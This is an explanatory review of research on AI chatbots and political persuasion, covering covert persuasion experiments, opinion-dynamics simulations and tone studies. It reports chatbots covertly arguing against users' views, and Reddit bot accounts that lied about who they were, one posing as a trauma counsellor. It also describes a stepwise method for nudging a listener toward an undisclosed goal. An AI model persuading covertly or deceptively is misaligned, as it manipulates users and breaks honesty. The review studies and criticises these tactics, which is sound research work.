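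Memory shifted the slant of answers towards the user's own party by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The researchers asked each question twice in each setting so they could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more when only one of them used memory than when neither did.

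The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, so a rule against endorsements would do little to prevent this kind of slant. The audit measured the answers and not readers' opinions, so it does not show whether such a small difference would influence anyone.

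### Room to move, and hostility

Measures of extremity can miss the effect of agreement on people already near the end of the scale, who have little room to move further out, and measures of certainty have the same problem. This makes it easier to detect a disagreeable chatbot moderating opinions than an agreeable one hardening them. An average increase in extremity may therefore come largely from people with moderate views becoming somewhat more extreme.

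People whose opinions become more extreme also don't necessarily become more hostile. Opinions and feelings can change separately, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with chatbots that posed as Democrats or Republicans.

Affective polarisation in that experiment was highest among people who had talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. It was 3.12 points lower among those whose fellow party member disagreed, mainly because they felt less warm towards their own party. It was lowest when a member of the opposing party agreed with them. The effect of agreement therefore depended on who seemed to be agreeing. Because everyone talked to a chatbot about politics, the experiment cannot show whether agreement within a party increased hostility or the other conversations reduced it.

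### Is agreement or opposition more likely to polarise?

There is stronger evidence that agreement makes people's opinions more extreme than that opposition does. Rathje and colleagues compared both with the same control and found that agreement made attitudes more extreme, while opposition made them less extreme. In most other experiments, too, opposing arguments persuaded people slightly or not at all. The best evidence that opposition can polarise comes from unusual conditions, such as insults about the issue a person cares about most or a month of posts by the other side's political elites.

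But the evidence that agreement polarises people also comes from unusual conditions. The chatbots that made people's views more extreme had been instructed to validate those views. Ordinary chatbots mix agreement with information that users may not have considered, which could explain why they have not had the same effect. The risk is greatest if a chatbot leaves that information out, and users are unlikely to notice when it does.

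## How large are the effects in everyday use and across a population?

In everyday use, a persuasive chatbot may have only about a tenth of the effect it has when people sit down to debate it. The best evidence comes from a field experiment published in November 2026, in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and barely changed those views. The total effect across a population also depends on how people then influence each other, which researchers have mostly studied with simulations.

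### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- Covert persuasion: a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Control: an unmodified chatbot.
- Open persuasion: an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

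Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

In the minimum-wage example, suppose one standard deviation is 30 points. If supporters and opponents both moved by these average amounts, the covert chatbot would narrow the gap between them from 60 points to 58, and the open conversation would narrow it to about 38.

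The main reason for the difference is probably exposure. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets rarely give it an opening to discuss economic policy, and anyone who never raises the subject pulls the average towards zero. If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation whenever it took place, the average would imply that about 9 percent of users had experienced one:

0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09

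It is just as possible that many people received much weaker persuasion. A covert chatbot still has to answer the user's question, which leaves little room for the many facts that make AI persuasive in experiments. Timing may also matter, because the effects of arguments from the first few weeks had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. People who can tell which view a chatbot is promoting may also give the answer they think is expected. Comparing the three groups cannot separate these explanations, because covert and open persuasion differed in several ways at once.

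On average, people moved slightly towards the covert chatbot's position, so the study found no overall backfire. If the groups were of similar size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true average effect could therefore be zero or a very small backfire, but a large average backfire is unlikely. A few people could still have moved away from the chatbot's position without changing the average much.

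The experiment is also a weak test of backfire, because people who do not realise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them have less reason to feel pushed. The result is therefore little evidence of how they would react to persuasion they noticed and did not want.

### When people can refuse

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. In their experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet participants stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that people find the conversations engaging, but they were paid survey-takers who had already agreed to take part.

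Voters who have not signed up for anything are harder to reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If everyone who replied had moved 10 points towards the campaign's position, the average shift among all the targeted voters would have been 0.17 points:

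0.017 × 10 = 0.17

A low reply rate does not show that the chatbots were unpersuasive. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

People may also resent being contacted. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the person would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

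The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers on 7-point scales. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing, US | Same, UK | AI instead of human, US | Same, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
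| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People objected to both the attempt to persuade them and the use of AI, but apparently for different reasons. They felt that the attempt to persuade them threatened their freedom of opinion, which fits reactance theory. The use of AI felt much less threatening to their freedom, but they saw it as an improper way to campaign. People who already saw AI as risky were especially likely to think worse of an organisation that used it.

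Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to react worst to an AI that was trying to persuade them. They found no sign of this in either country, and in Britain the objections to AI and to persuasion partly cancelled out. The intention to persuade reduced British people's willingness to talk to a human campaigner by about 0.43 points, but had almost no effect on their willingness to talk to an AI. British people who usually avoid political conversations were also relatively more willing to talk to the AI. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

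These results need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that people are more receptive to an opposing message when it comes from an AI, because a campaign's AI may not seem impartial. Lu and colleagues also gave every participant a message to judge, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked participants to imagine a conversation.

People's responses to imagined contact are a weak guide to their behaviour. Average willingness to take part was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, close to the middle of the scale, and people who report that much willingness may still ignore an unexpected text message. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone's opinion on the issue changed, so the resentment is a separate harm, not evidence of backfire. A campaign could win over the few people who reply while damaging its reputation with others, and a study that measures only the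 opinions of those who took part would miss the damage.

### How much influence does AI have outside experiments?

The case for large influence starts with evidence that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations were only fractions of a pound.

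AI has also persuaded people who did not know they were in an experiment. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, but they lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the accounts' tactics. The forum is a more realistic setting than a survey, although people who ask strangers to change their minds are unusually open to persuasion.

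Tadepalli thinks persuasion on this scale should have had visible effects by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of that. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

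The election result is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI is also very different from a conversation that answers a voter's objections. The influence operations are better evidence of how hard it is to find an audience, but OpenAI could report only the ones it caught.

Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for experiments do not hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of many studies, but participants in Velez and Liu's study did hold strong views, and a civil AI-written paragraph softened them.

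Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and it costs money. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign would therefore save only about a quarter to a half, even though generating the text may cost almost nothing.

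*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which people randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot were persuaded about as much as those assigned to watch a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes the difficulty of getting people to engage with chatbots as a substantial limit on the chatbots' influence.

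Lin and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots in the 2024 presidential election, but they compared their chatbots with advertisements tested in earlier elections, whereas Chen and colleagues tested both methods in the same experiment. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' experiment also typically wrote only 281 words in total, slightly fewer than the AI that beat champion debaters wrote in a single reply, so it had little chance to outperform the advertisements by supplying more information.

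The covert chatbot in Kalla's experiment achieved very little in eight weeks, because having users' attention for one purpose is not the same as having it for politics. A company that runs a popular chatbot also has its users' attention without having to knock on doors, but that may not be enough to influence their political views.

A small effect could still matter in a close vote. If a chatbot with many users moved 1 percent of them from one side to the other, the margin among those users would change by two percentage points. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, so its effects on the two sides would largely cancel out in a vote. A chatbot that pushed everybody in the same direction could shift the margin. That is a reason to watch for covert persuasion, but current evidence does not show that it already decides elections.

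### Simulated populations in which disagreement repels

An experiment can measure how a chatbot changes people's views, but those people then talk to friends, colleagues and strangers, who may reinforce the change or undo it. Researchers study these later effects by simulating a population in which each person has a position and people influence one another in pairs.

One common rule turns social judgment theory into arithmetic. In the version by Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution*, two people with positions a and b meet, and the distance between them determines what happens:

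- Distance below d1: they move towards each other, and a becomes a + μ(b − a).
- Distance between d1 and d2: neither moves.
- Distance of d2 or more: they move apart, and a becomes a − λ(b − a), unless this would take them past the end of the scale.

The first threshold, d1, is where people stop attracting each other, and d2 is where they start repelling each other. μ (mu) and λ (lambda) set how far people move each time. Chau and colleagues used 0.20 for attraction and 0.05 for repulsion because backfire in real experiments tends to be weaker than persuasion, when it appears at all. They describe backfire as perhaps the most controversial part of social judgment theory.

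Take a scale from 0 to 100, with d1 at 20 and d2 at 45. The table shows three meetings.

| Positions before | Distance | Response | Positions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 70 | 10 | Attraction | 62 and 68 |
| 40 and 70 | 30 | None | 40 and 70 |
| 20 and 80 | 60 | Repulsion | 17 and 83 |

If the last pair keep meeting, the distance between them grows by 10 percent each time, and they reach 0 and 100 at their sixth meeting.

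The same rule can split a whole population. Suppose people's positions are spread evenly along the scale, and consider someone at 60. People between 60 and 80 attract this person upwards, and an equal number between 40 and 60 attract them downwards. People at 15 or below are far enough away to repel them, which also pushes them up, and nobody is far enough above them to push them down. So 35 percent of possible meetings would move this person up and 20 percent would move them down. Someone at 40 drifts downwards for the same reason. As people collect at the two ends, those still in the middle meet more extremists, and the drift speeds up.

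The outcome depends heavily on how soon repulsion begins. With d1 still at 20, the model predicts:

| Repulsion begins at a distance of | Final pattern |
|---|---|
| 45 | Two extreme camps and nobody in between |
| 70 | Two extreme camps and at least one moderate group |
| 90 | Moderate groups only |

More generally, Chau and colleagues found that extreme and moderate groups cannot coexist if repulsion begins at a distance of less than half the scale. Even weak repulsion then empties the middle, given enough meetings. Without repulsion, this kind of model can never produce positions more extreme than the ones it started with, because two people who attract each other always end up between their old positions.

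People do not seem to follow the rule. Suppose a chatbot argued for a position of 100 to everyone in this population. With repulsion beginning at 45, it would drive away everyone at 55 or below, and only people above 80 would move towards it. Real chatbots tend to do the reverse and persuade opponents more than supporters. The students Takács and colleagues studied also moved towards people whose opinions were very far from their own. The simulations correctly show what repulsion would do to a population, but they are not evidence that repulsion exists.

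### Polarisation without repulsion

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, showed that a population can split into two camps even if nobody tries to distance their opinions from anyone else's. In their model, people exchange arguments and prefer to talk to those who think like them. A person's position depends on the balance of arguments for and against that they currently have in mind, and they can keep only a limited number in mind at once.

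Suppose Maya and Tom each remember four arguments about raising the minimum wage, three for and one against. If a person's position is the percentage of remembered arguments in favour, both are at 75%. Tom tells Maya an argument in favour that she has not heard before. She remembers it and forgets her oldest argument, which is the one against. All four of her arguments now favour the increase, so she is at 100%.

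Maya became more extreme by talking to someone who held exactly the same position. Under the distance-based rule, neither would have moved, because the distance between them was zero. Two people on the opposing side can push each other towards 0 in the same way. Forgetting makes a big difference, because Maya would have moved only to 80 if she had not forgotten the opposing argument.

Mäs and Flache also tested the idea in a group-discussion experiment with 96 people and found that exchanging arguments could drive groups apart without any repulsion. The sample was small, but the result fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that agreeable and disagreeable chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme attitudes became only when they supplied facts. A chatbot can do what Tom does for as long as the user likes, with a much larger stock of arguments.

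The two models have opposite implications for contact between opponents. In the first, disagreement repels people, so a chatbot that argues the other side will push their views apart, and it would be better to keep opponents away from each other. In the second, people polarise by collecting arguments from their own side, so separating opponents causes the problem, and hearing the other side's case should help. Most experiments with chatbots fit the second model better.

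Neither model can forecast how polarised a real country will become. Such simulations usually run until opinions settle, with no elections, no news and no one losing interest in the subject. They also assume that many small influences accumulate, but the effect of a real chatbot conversation may have mostly faded before the next one.

### Simulated people built from language models

Some researchers now replace the formulas with language models, which can respond to a message's content as well as its position on a scale. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) assigned a model one of 11 positions on remote work and one of five levels of stubbornness, showed it a post and asked for its new position. They repeated this for every combination of positions and stubbornness levels, using three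 models.

| Model | More extreme after a message from the opposing side | More extreme after a milder message from its own side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31% | 22% |

The first column looks like frequent backfire. In a simulated social network of 100 such agents, opinions also became more spread out when an algorithm recommended new contacts or posts. The variance of positions on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. Part of this increase came from agents with recommendations seeing more posts.

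The second column of the table gives one good reason not to treat the agents' responses as evidence about people. Agents that read a milder message from their own side became more extreme in about a fifth of cases, although moving towards the message would have made them more moderate. The agents therefore seem to drift towards the extremes even when nobody opposes them. A fair estimate of backfire would subtract the drift of similar agents that had read an unrelated post.

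The results also depend on which model simulates people. GPT-4o-mini produced backfire-like responses 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek. On average, DeepSeek's positions drifted towards one side of the remote-work question and GPT-4.1-mini's towards the other, regardless of what the models read. These differences come from how companies built and trained the models, so a researcher who relied on only one model could mistake its quirks for human psychology.

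An agent's conviction also comes only from a few words in a prompt describing a position and a level of stubbornness. The agent remembers nothing from one post to the next, and it has no friends who would disapprove if it wavered and no years of defending its view. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many popular accounts of people digging in when challenged, so a model told to play a stubborn person may imitate those accounts rather than the way stubborn people actually behave.

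About 3 percent of people moved away in experiments by Huang and colleagues, and under 10 percent did in experiments by Takács and colleagues. Both shares are far smaller than the share of simulated agents that moved away. The tasks differed from reading a post about remote work, but the gap is a reason not to fill in missing human data with simulated answers.

Results from the agents can still help researchers decide what to test. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post, the share of disagreeing agents that moved towards the post's position fell from 53 to 27 percent. The average response remained slightly positive, so the dismissive sentence made the post less persuasive but did not reverse its effect.

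## How can a persuasive system stay within the range a listener will consider?

A persuasive system could ask people which positions they accept and reject, then argue only for positions near the edge of what they accept. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers have instead tested chatbots that change how they present an opposing view. In those experiments, a courteous manner improved people's feelings about their opponents but did not make the arguments more persuasive.

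### Choosing each message from the listener's answers

Edge's *Latitudes of Acceptance* puts the idea simply: a persuader should pitch arguments inside a "bubble" around the listener's current belief. With the nine statements that the Sherifs used to measure latitudes, a chatbot could do this in four steps:

1. Ask which statement the listener finds most acceptable, which others are acceptable and which are objectionable.
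2. Argue for the acceptable statement nearest the chatbot's goal. If the listener already prefers that one, argue for the next statement towards the goal, provided the listener left it unmarked.
3. Ask the same questions again.
4. Continue if the listener's most acceptable statement has moved towards the goal, and otherwise stop.

Ana, for example, mildly opposes a higher minimum wage. The statements run from A (an increase is absolutely essential) to I (preventing an increase is absolutely essential), and the chatbot's goal is C (on the whole, there should be an increase). The first row of the table gives Ana's original answers, and the other rows are invented to show how the procedure might go.

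| | Most acceptable | Also acceptable | Unmarked | Objectionable | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | F | E, G | C, D, H | A, B, I | Argue for E |
| After conversation 1 | E | D, F | C, G, H | A, B, I | Argue for D |
| After conversation 2 | D | E, F | C, G | A, B, H, I | Argue for C |
| After conversation 3 | D | E | F, G | A, B, C, H, I | Stop |

Ana at first thought that no increase was slightly better, but by the end she thought that an increase was slightly better. The third conversation failed. She still prefers D, but she now objects to C, which she had previously left unmarked. A single rating from 0 to 100 might have shown only that her view had stopped changing, whereas the latitudes show that another attempt to persuade her in the same direction could go badly.

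The procedure helps much less with Ben, who campaigns against an increase. He accepts only G, H and I, and prefers H, so the chatbot may argue only for G, the position that on the whole there should be no increase. If Ben came to prefer G but still objected to F, the chatbot would have to stop, having argued for a position mildly opposed to its own goal.

Noise is another difficulty. E and F are so close that Ana might switch between them without hearing any argument, and the chatbot could then press on or give up because of chance. Few people will answer enough questions after every conversation to prevent this.

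### Where should the first message land?

Researchers who turn social judgment theory into rules disagree about how the unmarked statements work, and a designer would have to choose between them. *Modelling Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Hypergraphs* (2020), a study of simulated opinions, uses this function for a listener's response to a position at distance x:

- s(x) = exp(λx) if x ≤ φA
- s(x) = 0 if φA < x < φR
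- s(x) = −exp(λx) if x ≥ φR

φA (phi-A) is the distance at which acceptance ends, φR is the distance at which rejection begins, and λ (lambda) sets how the strength of the response changes with distance. The listener moves towards the position if the response is positive and away from it if the response is negative.

Ana starts at F. She accepts positions favouring an increase only as far as E, one step away, and rejects them from B onwards, four steps away. If λ is −0.5, her response in this version is 0.61 to E, zero to D and C, and −0.14 to B, so only E is worth arguing for.

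Chau and colleagues describe the unmarked range differently. They suggest that a position just outside the latitude of acceptance may still seem closer than it is, while one just short of the latitude of rejection may seem farther away. D would then be a reasonable first message and C a risky one. But in other accounts of the theory, the far edge of the unmarked range is the most persuasive place, which would make C the best choice. The theory's advice to stay within range therefore does not determine which of three neighbouring statements the chatbot should defend.

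### What evidence is there for small steps?

No published experiment appears to have had an AI measure people's latitudes and then vary whether its messages fell inside or outside them. The closest test with human-written messages is *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'* (Hameiri, Idan and colleagues, 2020), which studied Israeli Jews' attitudes to African refugees and asylum seekers. It used latitudes almost in reverse, with messages that exaggerated the listener's own position, sometimes to the point of absurdity, in the hope that listeners would recoil and reconsider.

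In a test of messages that exaggerated anti-refugee views in order to soften them, an extreme message loosened existing views more than moderate ones did among people with strong moral convictions on the subject. An even more extreme message caused similar surprise and a similar sense of threat, but did not work as well. This is some evidence that a message can be too far from a listener's views to work. But these messages were meant to cause backfire, so we can learn little from the result about how far an opposing argument should go.

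The evidence gives less reason for caution about opposing arguments than the bubble suggests. In Edge's example, someone who is strongly anti-gun moves further away on hearing the pro-gun position. Velez and Liu tested something very similar and found that a civil AI-written paragraph moved people towards the other side, even on the issues they cared about most. Frantzi and colleagues also found that the chatbots they tested sometimes had larger effects on people who began by disagreeing, and the results were largely unchanged when they excluded people with extreme opinions.

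Wise and colleagues read the conversations from their defence-spending experiment and had the impression that people with moderate views were more easily convinced, while some with more extreme views became entrenched in their reasoning. But the experiment's ratings gave only weak evidence of backfire.

A useful experiment would compare the stepwise chatbot with one that argued for C from the start for the same amount of time. The direct chatbot might well do better with someone like Ana, because she would hear the full case three times instead of once. The stepwise one has a better chance with people who would end a conversation with the direct one, so the researchers would have to count everyone who left early.

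### Small steps towards a hidden destination

The procedure raises an ethical objection even if it works. Ana agreed to hear an argument for statement E, which she already found acceptable, but not to a series of conversations meant to bring her round to C. Each step was mild enough that she might never have noticed the direction. A chatbot that remembers its users could continue this for months.

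The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to disclose its goal at the start, show Ana how her answers have changed and let her stop. Persuasion can still work when it is open. In Kalla's field experiment, one openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. But openness can also make persuasion less effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot has taken the other political side.

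Disclosure also makes small steps less useful. If the chatbot tells Ben that it wants him to support an increase, he can judge the whole conversation by that goal, which he finds objectionable, even while the chatbot is defending a statement he accepts. The method may therefore depend on the listener not thinking about where the steps lead, which would be a good reason not to use it. Researchers could test whether it does by disclosing the goal to only half the participants.

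Little research has examined what people consider fair. In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (2014), participants judged persuasive messages in several moral dilemmas, and about half found them acceptable. Acceptance varied with the situation but did not differ significantly by who was doing the persuading, and emotional appeals reduced it in two scenarios. The study is old and did not cover gradual persuasion, where each message may seem harmless even if the whole sequence does not.

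Staying within the range a listener will accept can also mean leaving out true claims. Suppose good evidence shows that the last increase in the minimum wage caused no job losses. That evidence supports statements Ben rejects, so a chatbot confined to his latitude of acceptance would have a reason to omit it. Ben would have a pleasant conversation but learn nothing that challenged him. A designer can avoid this by limiting the chatbot's tone but not which true claims it may make. That only makes sense if tone matters, which several experiments have tested.

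### Keeping the argument and changing the manner

Hruschka and Appel compared chatbots that opposed people's views in different styles. Participants used 11-point scales to rate their views on four issues: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot.

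The chatbots differed in their instructions:

- The firm chatbot gave counterarguments and avoided phrases that signal openness.
- The receptive chatbot gave counterarguments while hedging, acknowledging the participant's view and avoiding flat contradiction.
- The listening chatbot did the same and also asked questions.
- The control chatbot asked about the participant's experience with firefighters.

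The first experiment, in January 2025, used data from 508 Democrats and Republicans. The second, a few weeks later, used data from 527 people chosen to resemble the American population, and left out the chatbot that was receptive but asked no questions. The table combines the two experiments and gives effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. "Opponents" are people who disagree with the participant on the issue.

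| Comparison | Movement towards the middle of the scale | Warmth towards opponents | Opinion of opponents' character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening chatbot against control | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) |
| Listening chatbot against firm chatbot | No significant difference | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.71) | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) |

Courtesy made no detectable difference to persuasion, but it clearly affected how people felt about their opponents. People who talked to the listening chatbot ended up 0.55 standard deviations warmer than those who talked to the firm one, but only 0.23 warmer than the control group, who chatted about firefighters. This implies that the firm chatbot left people roughly 0.3 standard deviations colder than the control chat did. The same subtraction gives no difference in opinions of opponents' character. A firm chatbot can therefore bring people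 closer to their opponents' position while making them like those opponents less.

Asking questions may have helped, but the evidence is unclear. In the first experiment, the receptive chatbot that asked no questions left people about as warm towards opponents as the control did, so its politeness seems to have prevented the harm without adding a benefit. Hruschka and Appel say their design does not allow a detailed comparison of receptiveness and listening. The effect on opinions is also less certain than it appears from the combined figures, because the groups in the first experiment alone did not differ significantly (p = .24).

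People who talked to the listening chatbot were also more willing than those who talked to the firm one to talk to the same AI again (by 1.35 standard deviations) and to talk to a person who disagreed with them (by 0.29). They scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning they were readier to admit that their view on the issue might be wrong. They wrote more receptively during the conversation, but not when they then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. The researchers measured everything on the same day, so the experiments do not show whether the effects lasted.

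These results support limits on tone. A chatbot can be polite without losing any of its effect on opinions or leaving out unwelcome facts. However, "receptive" language includes hedging. If the evidence on job losses is strong, a chatbot that adds "perhaps" to every sentence about it misrepresents the evidence as surely as one that leaves it out. Rules on tone should therefore cover insults, acknowledgement and listening, but not how confidently a chatbot states its claims, which should depend on the evidence.

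Hruschka and Appel counted any movement towards the middle of the scale as a reduction in polarisation. This measure is open to the same objection as the chatbot that steered people towards the midpoint on Ukraine, because the middle depends on how researchers word the two ends. If one scale runs from abolishing the minimum wage to doubling it, and another from freezing it to raising it by a tenth, their middles differ, and the same person could count as an extremist on one and a moderate on the other.

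The two researchers accept part of this objection. They note that polarisation can rise because a marginalised group is demanding equal rights, and argue that compromise is not a reasonable goal when one side's views are racist, sexist or homophobic. They chose issues they thought fell within normal democratic disagreement. But somebody has to decide which issues qualify, and people who disagree with that decision will not regard the chatbot as neutral. It is more honest for a chatbot to state the position it is arguing for than to present the centre of a scale as no position.

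### Letting listeners make the case

A system can also keep arguments acceptable by having listeners write them. Someone asked to argue for a higher minimum wage can choose reasons they find at least bearable. Earlier research on persuasion also suggests that arguments people produce themselves have a more lasting influence on them, although this advantage shrinks when good arguments are hard to think of.

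In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 527 American Democrats and Republicans, of whom 469 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against their own view on subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling, and the chatbot took the opposite side. It either debated to win or looked for common ground. Some participants could earn an extra £1 for good arguments. Two weeks later, 350 participants did the same task on a new subject.

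In a study by Zhu and colleagues, people who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side's position than people who played devil's advocate. The gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank more, by 0.21. Zhu and colleagues had expected playing devil's advocate to reduce hostility more.

The reason is probably what participants heard from the chatbot. When they defended their own view, it gave them the case against that view, as in most of the experiments where chatbots persuade. When they played devil's advocate, it fluently defended what they already believed. The experiment therefore shows that producing opposing arguments is a poor exercise when an eloquent chatbot is defending the participant's own view, but not that it is useless in general. In the moment, devil's advocates who faced the chatbot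 understood the other side less well than those who wrote an essay alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. About 17 percent of them also failed to argue against their own view as instructed.

People who defended their view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay, by 0.43 standard deviations. The difference in how they saw the two groups also narrowed more, by 0.33, though this fell just short of significance (p = .058). Both estimates are rough because only 58 people wrote essays.

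The chatbot's tone mattered only for the devil's advocates, whose hostility fell by 0.26 standard deviations more with a collaborative chatbot than with an adversarial one. The researchers had predicted that an adversarial debate would backfire among people defending their own view, but debate and discussion did about equally well with this group. The bonus made no difference to hostility.

In the group that did best at first, the difference in how members saw the two sides had rebounded by the start of the second session. The researchers asked about opponents on a new issue in that session, so they could not tell whether feelings about opponents on the original issue had lasted. The chatbot also did not change opinions on three issues outside the conversation.

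The devil's advocates may have benefited after a delay. Their general tendency to consider other people's perspectives did not change significantly during either session, but between the two sessions it rose by 0.58 points on a standard questionnaire, or 0.17 standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have forgotten the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own. However, this analysis was exploratory, a third of the participants did not return, and the comparison with people who wrote essays relied on ten people. The effect needs testing in a larger study before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

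As a side effect, support for democratic norms fell by 0.35 standard deviations among people who defended their own view against the chatbot, relative to those who defended it in an essay. Before the conversation, 44 percent of answers were already at the top of that scale, so the measure could detect a decline much more easily than an improvement. Still, a chatbot that makes people more moderate about postal voting does not necessarily increase their support for democratic norms.

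### Changing who seems to be speaking

Listeners may find the same position easier to consider when it comes from an unexpected source. Kim and colleagues tested this with chatbots that posed as Democrats or Republicans. Each of the 1,983 participants chose an issue that mattered to them and described their position. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 then agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

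The table compares three of the groups with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. The warmth gap between the two parties is in points out of 100, and the last two columns use 5-point scales.

| Chatbot | Warmth gap | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with that party's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
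| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The agreeing opponent worked best, mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other party. It also reduced the perceived distance between the two parties' positions by 9.64 points from an average of 49.5, compared with 4.62 points for the disagreeing ally. The disagreeing ally had significant effects only among Democrats. The result for the disagreeing opponent is fragile, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

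Even the chatbots that disagreed with participants did not detectably change their positions. That is unusual, but the conversations were short and the chatbots were not designed to persuade. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one difference remained. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.89 points farther from their own view, down from 5.36 points immediately after the conversation.

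Such a chatbot might struggle outside an experiment. People gave the highest satisfaction scores to conversations with an ally who agreed with them, but these also left the warmth gap widest. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users would have little reason to offer the other kinds of conversation.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) suggests that when a chatbot speaks as a member of the opposing party, the content of the conversation matters more than its friendliness. An AI model rated 4,012 conversations, including some with control chatbots, on how friendly and empathetic the chatbot was and how far it contradicted stereotypes of the other party. In one experiment, a control chatbot that talked about cats and dogs scored 0.22 points higher than the partisan chatbot for empathy on a 5-point scale, and about the same for friendliness. Yet the partisan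 chatbot was the one that made people warmer towards the other party.

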